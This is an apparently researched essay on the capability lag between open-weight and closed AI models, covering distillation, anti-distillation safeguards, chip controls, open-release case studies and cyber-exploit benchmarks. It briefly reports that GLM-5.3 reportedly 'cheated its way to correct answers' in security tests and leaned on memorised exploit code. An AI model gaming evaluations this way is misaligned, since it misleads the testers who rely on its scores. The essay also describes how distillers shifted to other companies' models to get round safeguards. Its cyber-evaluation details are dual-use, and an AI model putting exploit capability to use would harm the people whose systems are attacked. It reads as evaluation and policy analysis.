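If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls 6-fold a year, as Epoch's benchmark-based estimate implies, followers with a sixteenth of the computing would lag by about 19 months. At 60-fold a year, the top of Scher's range, they would lag by eight. The actual lag of six and a half months is shorter than either, which suggests that the followers are getting help. The one-sixteenth figure compares whole countries, though, and American companies divide their chips among several competing developers and many customers. If the training runs that matter differ only fourfold in computing, a 16-fold yearly fall would give a lag of six months. This doesn't show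 that the followers caught up independently, because Scher's figures already assume that latecomers use other people's methods, data and models, but it leaves no additional catch-up that only distillation could explain.

Ideas can spread without anyone training on a rival's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, staff changing jobs, and people working out a method from public information. It also suggests that developers put more effort into a problem once someone has shown it can be solved. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information.

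R1 illustrates the difference between following a closed model and distilling from it. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of having taken o1's hidden reasoning. But R1-Zero needed only reinforcement learning, and *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* later repeated that approach without a teacher model's reasoning traces. These replications can't show what DeepSeek did in private, but they do show that a competent team could have closed much of the gap to o1 knowing little more than that the approach worked.

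### ByteDance's refusal to distil

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told its AI division, Seed, not to distil other companies' models. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* quotes him as asking the team to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals". The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation might keep closing the gap to Claude but would make it hard to overtake. The Information reported that another reason for the instruction was to avoid trouble with the White House.

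This looks like a useful natural experiment, because ByteDance is richer than most of its Chinese rivals and has the expertise, as one of the three institutions behind *DAPO*, yet it trails some of them. According to The Economist, Zhang acknowledged that forgoing distillation was causing the company to fall behind. UDN's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」* reports that employees told The Information that the company's reluctance to distill was seen as one reason its language models lag.

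The comparison has several weaknesses. ByteDance staff had argued about distillation for a long time before July, so there is no clear date when the company stopped and no way to compare scores before and after. People who wanted to distil have an interest in blaming the lag on not being allowed to. ByteDance also keeps nearly all of its language models closed, so it differs from its rivals in strategy as well as in training, and it can afford weaker models for a while because it earns money elsewhere. Smaller companies that depend on each release for attention have stronger reasons to work on their benchmark scores.

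The ban also seems to cover more than American models. AI Under Heaven describes it as covering every model that isn't ByteDance's own, and UDN reports internal checks to enforce a prohibition that includes open-source models. If ByteDance has fallen behind as a result, its lag shows the effect of having no outside teacher models, which is larger than the effect of losing only American ones. Most Chinese developers are not about to lose all outside teachers.

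ByteDance's experience therefore supports the view that distillation gives an advantage, mainly because the company's leaders accept that giving it up sets the company back. It doesn't show how many months the advantage amounts to.

### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure measures tokens of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also bans accounts, and has begun to charge for requests that it recognises as distillation and refuses. The Economist reports that these measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. Accepting such a large loss is good evidence that Anthropic believes distillation hurts it, though that belief could be wrong.

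Cutting extracted reasoning by 99% reduces what a student model can learn by less than 99%, because Claude's final answers and the commands it issues as an agent are also useful training data. If the number of harvested exchanges fell by 90% to 99% from the 190 million in the September report, 1.9 to 19 million would remain, compared with 16 million in the February report. If returns diminish as steeply as they did for R1's traces, a careful developer might lose little. Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it notices, and it has warned that its countermeasures may not keep working.

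Distillers could also switch to another company's models, and apparently some did. In late October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash released on 17 October, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Anthropic's tighter defences had reportedly pushed them towards OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. The claims come from anonymous sources, and neither developer had confirmed them.

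If these claims are true, Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence of how well open developers would do without a closed model to distil from. It trailed by less on the Progress Index at release than K3 had, so by that measure Moonshot hadn't slowed down. But K3.1 Pro had a strong teacher, and some of its training probably happened before Anthropic's defences were fully working.

The first signs of a slowdown came in November. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters due that month, was late partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's were increasingly hard to use. By these accounts, the safeguards delay developers and lead to the use of somewhat weaker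 teacher models, but they don't stop distillation.

### Separating distillation from chips

Chinese developers were losing access to computing at about the same time. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies advanced computing above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

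The most widely repeated forecast mixes the two causes. In late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, up from the three to six months Mozilla estimated in September. The article first attributes the increase to chip restrictions together with other developments, and later to distillation curbs. It doesn't name anyone who calculated the nine months. Nine months falls within the six to twelve that a near-doubling would give, but it shouldn't count as a second estimate supporting Khan.

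Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation affect post-training, so he expects them to delay intermediate releases in the near term, while a loss of computing affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Moonshot's expectations are consistent with his point about computing. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might slip to about the middle of 2027. Because that forecast concerns access to chips, the delays should not be attributed to limits on distillation.

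Zhipu fits less neatly. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Chan would expect this kind of intermediate update to suffer first, but it was the new flagship, GLM-5.5, that came late. One possible reason is that a flagship also needs post-training, and a developer won't want to release it until it clearly beats the smaller model. GLM-5.4 may also be weaker than it would have been with unrestricted access to Claude, which we couldn't tell from its release date.

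The new rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its original November date, although Reuters' source expects the rule to push the release into 2027. A model due in November must have been far along in training before the rule took effect on the 19th, and existing data centres could keep operating for another three months. Older chip shortages could still have contributed to the delay, and the explanation that involves distillation comes from a single anonymous person.

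The two effects may also interact. Lambert regards distillation as a substitute for computing power, since a developer that can't buy chips can pay for a stronger model's answers instead. In that case, losing both chips and distillation would hurt a developer more than the two separate losses combined, because neither could make up for the other. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. If it depends on them heavily, a developer that has already lost its chips would lose less from the new defences.

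Over the next year, differences between companies could provide a cleaner test of whether computing or access to closed models for distillation matters more. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If computing is the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two. If losing access to closed models matters more, all four should slow down, and a company that had not been distilling, such as ByteDance, should gain on them. Zhipu, which has been working with Huawei, was the first to be reported late.

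## Whether open release shortens the lag

Open developers learn from what other developers publish as well as by distilling closed models. How much a publication shortens the lag depends on how long followers would have taken without it. The best way to estimate that is to compare cases in which developers published different things. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and o1, and Google DeepMind at first withheld those of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures. Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, and DeepSeek shared those of R1.

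### What a release can save

A follower needs chips, a method that works, and training data. If it can work on all three at once, it is ready when the slowest is done:

delay = max(compute delay, method delay, data delay).

A release saves time only if it shortens the longest of these delays, and only until the next longest takes over. Suppose a developer publishes its training data, which cuts everyone's data delay from ten months to one. For three invented followers, with all figures in months, the effect would be:

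| Follower | Compute | Method | Data | Delay without the release | Delay with it | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced company | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Company new to the field | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| University short of chips | 14 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The university still has to wait 14 months for its chips, so the data may save it money but not time. The new company saves one month. If the developer had published its method instead, the new company would have saved nothing, because collecting the data would still have taken ten months. If the developer had published both, and the method delay had also fallen to one month, the company would have saved six months. So it is a mistake to estimate how much time each part of a release saves and add up the results.

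Publishing the weights removes all three delays for anyone who wants the same model or a modest improvement on it, but a developer who wants to go well beyond it faces them again.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it through an API. In 2022, Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities examined GPT-3 and eight similar models for *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the most thorough study of what happened next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months but published nothing about it for another year. Google took about 18 months, and both companies kept their models closed.

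The first successful attempt to rebuild GPT-3 and share the result was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3. Researchers could get its weights on request. *OPT* (2022) called the model comparable to GPT-3, and Cottier accepted this because OPT-175B's accuracy was only about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse, and he replied that he probably wouldn't count it as a success if he were starting again. If so, the wait for an open GPT-3 was longer than 23 months.

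Most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began building the model. Its project lasted 78 days, 33 of them spent on training, according to Cottier (2022) in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. The formula therefore needs another term for the time before a follower decides to try. Cottier thinks a late decision also held back DeepMind and Google, which already had the chips, data and engineers but didn't yet know how useful such a model would be. He estimates that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than expected from trends at the time, and that knowing about it sped up the two companies' work by six months (90% range: one to 18 months). A DeepMind researcher told him that the company had already started to build larger models, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

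By comparison, Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed OPT by only two weeks. He puts the cost of the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT, and attributes most of the difference to the better chips available by then. Across the models he studied, he considers access to computing the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Data mattered much less, since collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000.

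EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer group, also set out to rebuild GPT-3. A cloud company lent it chips for free, but EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used at most a third as much computing as GPT-3 and performed clearly worse. By the formula, having OpenAI's code and data would not have helped EleutherAI build a full replica any sooner, because it didn't have enough chips to train one.

Cottier estimates that EleutherAI's smaller model, which it did finish, was delayed two months by the lack of open code and four weeks by the lack of a large enough dataset. If only the longest delay counted, solving the data problem alone would have saved no time. The delays probably added up in part because the same few part-time volunteers did both jobs. A small group therefore probably gains a little from almost any release, while a large company gains only from a release of whatever is holding it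 up.

All these estimates are rough. Cottier acknowledges that they rest largely on his own judgement after about 500 hours of work, and they come from a single family of models.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. When Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website. Many objected that they couldn't reproduce the results, and DeepMind promised to release the program within six months, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind released it on 11 November, according to a note added to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Academics could request the weights, but companies could not use them. *Same Seed, Different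 Top Prediction* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still the only source of the weights two years later.

Outsiders had started on their own versions long before November. The start-up Chai Discovery posted its paper on Chai-1 in October 2024, and researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1 on 19 November. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates ByteDance's version, Protenix, to January 2025. Boltz-1 came only eight days after DeepMind released its code, so it can't have used much of that code and is a good example of what outsiders can do with only a published method.

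Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) describe in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* how they built the model, starting from the description in the supplement to DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper. They trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, up to the same date as DeepMind had. They added about 270,000 structures from a dataset published by OpenFold, an earlier open project. They also changed parts of the design, for example by reordering steps in the network so that each could use the result of the one before. Training took roughly a quarter of the computing that AlphaFold 3 needed.

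On 541 recent structures, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 were about equally accurate. AlphaFold 3 had a slight lead on one overall measure, which Wohlwend and colleagues think came from extra training data for DNA and RNA. In its own test, Chai Discovery found that Chai-1 placed drug-like molecules correctly 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 76%. About 42% of AlphaFold 3's predictions failed at least one check of simple physical rules, such as the minimum distance between atoms, compared with 57% for Boltz-1 and 73% for Chai-1. The MIT team later added a correction step that reduced Boltz-1's failure rate to 3%.

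The replicas matched AlphaFold 3 less closely on antibodies. Their developers had tested them mostly on general collections of structures, but *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* describes a separate test on antibodies and T-cell receptors, another kind of immune protein, in which AlphaFold 3 generally beat both Boltz-1 and Chai-1. In another benchmark, cited in *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target 47.9% of the time, well ahead of the other models.

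Sources disagree about whether Boltz-2, the 2025 successor, closed this gap. EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, puts it slightly behind AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies, whereas *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* puts it ahead. Newer open models probably have closed it. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that three of them beat AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of antibody problems, with the best scoring 68.2% to AlphaFold 3's 60.9%, though the company's business depends on such models. ByteDance claims that its Protenix-v1, which came out in February 2026, 21 months after DeepMind's paper, beats AlphaFold 3 across many benchmarks with the same training data cut-off date and a similar model size. Outsiders matched AlphaFold 3's average accuracy in about six months but seem to have needed well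 over a year for antibodies.

The replicas also differed in how much others could do with them. Chai-1 came without training code, and the downloaded model is only for non-commercial use, according to the abstract posted on PREreview. Goddard, in *Should ChimeraX structure prediction focus on Boltz-1, Chai-1, AlphaFold 3, ...?*, thought Boltz-1 was the only one that was open, including its training data. He was choosing a model to support in ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, and cited a review suggesting that this openness would attract the most developers. An exact copy of AlphaFold 3 took longer, and the OpenFold group had only a preview of one by November 2025, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025).

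For most kinds of structure, the data were public and the computing was affordable, so the longest delay probably came from turning a long technical description into a program that trained properly. Releasing the code in May 2024 would have saved much of that time, but releasing DeepMind's extra training data would have saved little, except perhaps for DNA and RNA.

A full release might also have slowed later progress. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* says that the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 led to the "global race" to rebuild it. If companies had been able to use the original starting in May, they would have had a good model six months earlier. But fewer people would have had a reason to build replicas, and the open models that now seem to beat AlphaFold 3 might have come later. Restricted access also gave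 Meta a motive to build OPT. It complained that researchers couldn't study GPT-3 properly without its weights.

### o1

OpenAI published much less about how it trained o1 than about how it trained GPT-3, yet DeepSeek's R1 followed o1-preview after only 130 days. The lag evidently depends on more than whether the method is published. Followers of GPT-3 had to pay for a very large pretraining run, whereas DeepSeek was building its base model, V3, anyway and spent less than $300,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1.

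The timing of V3 also limits how much OpenAI's secrecy can have delayed DeepSeek. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, only weeks before R1. If it couldn't start on R1 until V3's base model was ready, then knowing OpenAI's full method in September would have brought R1 forward by only weeks. The difference could have been somewhat larger, because V3's base model was probably finished some time before its release. DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning before o1 came out, in which case 130 days underestimates how long it takes to rediscover such a method.

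### LLaMA and R1

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and Stanford's Alpaca and the university project Vicuna followed in March. Having LLaMA's weights meant that the Stanford team didn't have to pretrain a model itself. Pretraining LLaMA 7B took 82,000 chip-hours, which would have taken 14 months on the team's eight chips. Renting more chips would have been faster, but at $2 per chip-hour it would have cost about $164,000, several hundred times what the team spent on Alpaca. Meta's data and training code, without the weights, would have reduced that cost very little.

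Without LLaMA, the team would have had to use another base model. Judging by Lambert's timelines of open models, OPT and BLOOM (from an international research collaboration) dated from 2022, and the small Pythia models came out in April 2023. The next widely used small model from another company was Mistral 7B, in September. LLaMA therefore saved such projects between zero and about seven months, depending on how good a base model they needed. Since a student gets most of its ability from its base model, the saving seems closer to seven months for anyone who wanted a useful chatbot.

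But the many derivatives of LLaMA did not catch up with closed models. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the first open model to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo came 17 months after LLaMA, and Meta itself had pretrained it at great expense.

R1's weights also became useful sooner than the published description of its training method. LIMO, trained partly on R1's traces, came out within weeks of R1's release, while the groups that repeated the reinforcement learning took until March. By then, Alibaba's QwQ-32B could also have generated good mathematical traces, so R1's weights made such traces available at most two months earlier, unless Alibaba needed R1 to build QwQ-32B.

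| Original model | What outsiders could get at first | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Method, paid service | Gopher, closed | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | Method, paid service | OPT-175B, weights on request | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Method, website, public training structures | Chai-1 and Boltz-1 | 5 to 6 months |
| o1-preview | Paid service with summaries of the reasoning | R1 | 4.3 months |
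| LLaMA | Weights, method | Alpaca and Vicuna, built on LLaMA | weeks |
| R1 | Weights, method | LIMO, trained partly on R1's traces | weeks |

The short intervals in the last two rows are not comparable with the others because Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMO only had to add to models that other companies had already trained. Gopher, OPT, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and R1 each had to match a model whose weights their developers couldn't get.

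### How releases build on one another

A release can also contribute to later models through several other developers. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* calls this a diffusion cascade, and one example starts with OpenAI's GPT-2. NVIDIA based its Megatron model heavily on GPT-2 and published Megatron's training code in September 2019. It later extended the code to much larger models. Meta used the code for OPT-175B, EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX-20B, and the BLOOM collaboration for its model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also used it for a model that it kept closed.

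Sid Black, one of the main developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, found NVIDIA's code frustrating to extend but was glad to have it because it was fast. Aaron Gokaslan, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a graduate student, said that with this code and enough money a high school student could do the same. He may have been exaggerating, but his remark fits the formula, because public code had shortened the method delay so much that money for chips had become the main obstacle.

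Among recent language models, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 shows most clearly what each earlier release contributed. DeepSeek published an improved R1 in May 2025, and Z.ai published GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air in July. Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air's base model partly on R1's traces and released the result as INTELLECT-3 later that year. In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-3 did better than Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air.

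By a rough estimate, the base model saved Prime Intellect about three months. Pretraining one with as much computing as Olmo 3's would have occupied its 512 chips for that long, on top of the two months the project took. The estimate leaves out the time needed to collect trillions of tokens of text and learn to run pretraining at that scale. It also assumes that Prime Intellect had no other base model to use. Several strong open models were available by mid-2025, so without this one it would probably have used another and ended up with a slightly worse model at about the same time.

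Developers that pretrain their own models reuse one another's designs. The Institute of Foundation Models, for example, used designs from Qwen3 and DeepSeek for K2-Horizon. Lambert considers such reuse a strength of Chinese developers. He argues that they settle on common standards and spread breakthroughs faster because they build on their rivals' work and share ideas deliberately. American researchers also trade technical secrets, but mostly in conversation with friends at other companies. Lambert doesn't estimate how many months this saves.

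### Wider access, better open models and a faster frontier

Whether these releases shorten the lag depends on who benefits. They can help more groups match existing open models, improve the best open model, or help closed developers advance the frontier.

There is plenty of evidence that open release widens access. The groups that made Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMO could not have afforded to pretrain the base models they used. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could download OPT-175B, when only about a dozen organisations had trained anything similar. Wider access matters a great deal to people who use or study such models, but by itself it doesn't change the lag, which depends only on the best open model.

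It is less certain that releases bring the best open model closer to the frontier. K2-Horizon is some evidence that they do, since other people's designs helped its developer, a newcomer, come close to the leading open-weight models, though not overtake them. The leading open developers already have good methods and data of their own, and some are short of chips, so by the formula another public dataset would save them nothing.

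Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that distillation lets Chinese companies skip only part of the training, so they still need American chips for the rest. McGuire wants tighter controls on those chips, which gives him a reason to stress their importance, but Moonshot's expectation that its releases would slow without overseas computing supports him. Published weights, unlike data or code, contain the result of computing that somebody else paid for. A follower who is short of chips can build on those weights, but doing so rarely helps whoever already has the best open model.

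A single release and the general practice of releasing models also have very different effects. Strong open models now come out so often that withholding one would usually delay the next advance by only a few weeks. The same was true of AlphaFold 3's replicas, three of which appeared between October 2024 and January 2025. If every developer stopped publishing, each would have to rediscover what the others knew, and the best open developers might well fall several months further behind. This is a guess, because developers have never all stopped publishing.

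The evidence is weakest for the claim that open releases speed up closed developers. Lambert recalls that when Llama was the best open model, researchers in both the United States and China used it in experiments, and he thinks the results influenced later models. Qwen now has that role. But closed developers rarely disclose which outside work they used. AI21's use of NVIDIA's code is only a minor example, because AI21 was never one of the leading developers.

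Cottier, by contrast, saw no significant benefit to Google, DeepMind or OpenAI from the weights and code that others released after GPT-3. He was 90% confident that training code published a year or more late would bring their next models forward by a month at most. But he studied a period when open models were about two years behind. A closed developer has more to learn from an open model that is only three to six months behind, especially if it comes with a detailed technical report.

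If closed developers do benefit, open release shortens the lag by less than it speeds up open models. If a published training method brings the next open model forward by three months and the next closed one by two, the lag shrinks by only one month. Under the formula, the lag could even grow. A closed developer with plenty of chips may be waiting mainly for better ideas, as DeepMind and Google were before GPT-3, while an open developer may be waiting for chips. A published method would then save months only for the closed developer. No one has documented a case of this, and it would be hard to recognise from the outside.

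## Dangerous capabilities in open reproductions

A model needs much the same skills to exploit a flaw in a program as to find and fix it. Developers who reproduce a closed model's programming ability therefore tend to reproduce some of its ability to attack computers, whether or not they mean to. How much harm this adds depends on what attackers could already do.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools allow. An analyst has to name a specific threat, work out how serious it is and how well people defend against it without the open model, and then estimate what the model adds. The paper found that research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models.

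How much an open model adds can depend entirely on the baseline. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model writes attack code, and the testers' software runs the code to see how far it gets. GLM-5.3 reached the last stage, running any code the attacker chooses, on seven of the 41 flaws, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

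GLM-5.3 adds a lot to what people could download a month earlier, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 hadn't reached the last stage on any flaw. It adds almost nothing to Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave that model only to selected defenders, so most attackers never had it. The comparison with closed models on general sale is harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that, according to sceptics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 adds to GPT-5.5 only the help that GPT-5.5's safeguards would have refused. And since these flaws are old, a skilled attacker may find published attack code for some of them and would mainly save time by using GLM-5.3.

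These comparisons can all be right, but for different attackers. GLM-5.3 adds little for a well-staffed intelligence agency but may greatly help a criminal with modest skills. An open model's safeguards do little to limit this help, since users can remove them from downloaded weights and the developer can't recall the copies.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large total. In joint British and American tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3, whose weights came out six weeks later, scored 32%. Moonshot could fairly have said that K3 added only 8 points. Five releases of that size would take open models from 24% to 64%, and all five developers could say the same. If *c*<sub>k</sub> is the score of the best open model after the *k*-th release, then

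(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>) + (*c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>n−1</sub>) = *c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>.

The small steps add up to the total improvement over the starting point, and GLM-5.3 alone accounted for most of it. US government testers gave it about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%), but they counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, and K3 may not have had that advantage.

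Fixing the baseline at a date such as the start of 2026 shows the total risk added since then, but attributes all of it to the latest developer. Neither kind of baseline works when two companies release equally capable models in the same week, because each model adds no risk once the other is available, even though the two together account for all the added risk. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge one developer's decision, but it can badly understate the effect of many developers releasing strong models one after another.

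### Measured lags in cybersecurity

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the cyber lag. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually call for more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

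AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking. So AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag, at least for long attacks.

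AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter. AISI's internal tests had put the open models of January to September 2025 six to ten months behind, so the lag seems to have narrowed.

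AISI then tested Kimi K3 together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, to measure what those models could do at most. These are the results for the three groups of models in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), with the leading models' average ExploitBench score taken from The Decoder:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
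|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. The assessment does not estimate K3's lag in months, but Chris McGuire told CFR that it is closer to six months.

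K3 did much worse here than expected from its general scores. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this, which is plausible because the public versions of closed models refuse many requests for attack code. But distillers don't always end up with models that are weak at hacking, since Zhipu was also on Anthropic's list and its next model was much better at writing exploits.

Zhipu announced that model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held the weights back for two weeks because the model could find and exploit flaws. Zhipu spent that time evaluating the model with vetted security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

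Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier differ by two or three months. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind on a version of its capability index built from cyber benchmarks. The two organisations use different sets of tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference, since a model that has improved mostly at writing exploits will look closer to the frontier on tests that give exploit writing more weight.

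Longer operations again look harder for open models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a route into a network, coordinate several dependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three at least once. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 had been the first open model to complete any, in August. In separate tests that weren't identical, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to complete a scenario, open models took seven or eight months to follow.

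All these figures depend heavily on how the testers set up the model. When Japan's institute first ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, it averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than the 2.80 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's logs contained no code submissions to the scoring tool for 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings, which mainly affected whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. On 2 October the institute had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That finding was about GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had already been available for a month.

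### Checking the lag against Mythos Preview

These lags can be tested against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Adding each lag to that date gives the period in which an open-weight model should have matched it.

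| Source of the lag | Lag | Expected match for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI official, June 2026 | 5 to 7 months | 7 September to 7 November 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.3, September 2026 | about 4 months | about 7 August 2026 |
| Epoch AI on GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |

The figure in the top row comes from Andrew Strait of AISI, quoted in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Only his estimate and AISI's from July are predictions. CAISI and Epoch measured their lags on GLM-5.3 itself, so it would be circular to use those lags to predict when GLM-5.3 would arrive.

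GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, a little under five months after Mythos Preview. The two models were about equally good at writing exploits, at least in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). A difference of six could easily be due to chance. On this test, then, GLM-5.3 caught up within AISI's range and slightly earlier than Strait had suggested.

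Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it competes with Zhipu and has warned for months about the spread of such abilities. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents GLM-5.3 as confirming those warnings. But government testers in Japan and the United States, who had no such stake, also found a very large improvement over earlier open models.

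A bigger concern is that ExploitBench may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The flaws it tests are already public, along with fixes, analyses and some attack code, and a model trained a few months later has had more chance to read them. Japan's institute says it can't tell from its results whether a model remembered such material or worked out the attack. In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code it recalled from memory played some part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also recall code, so this doesn't necessarily distort the comparison, but it makes a good score weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar software.

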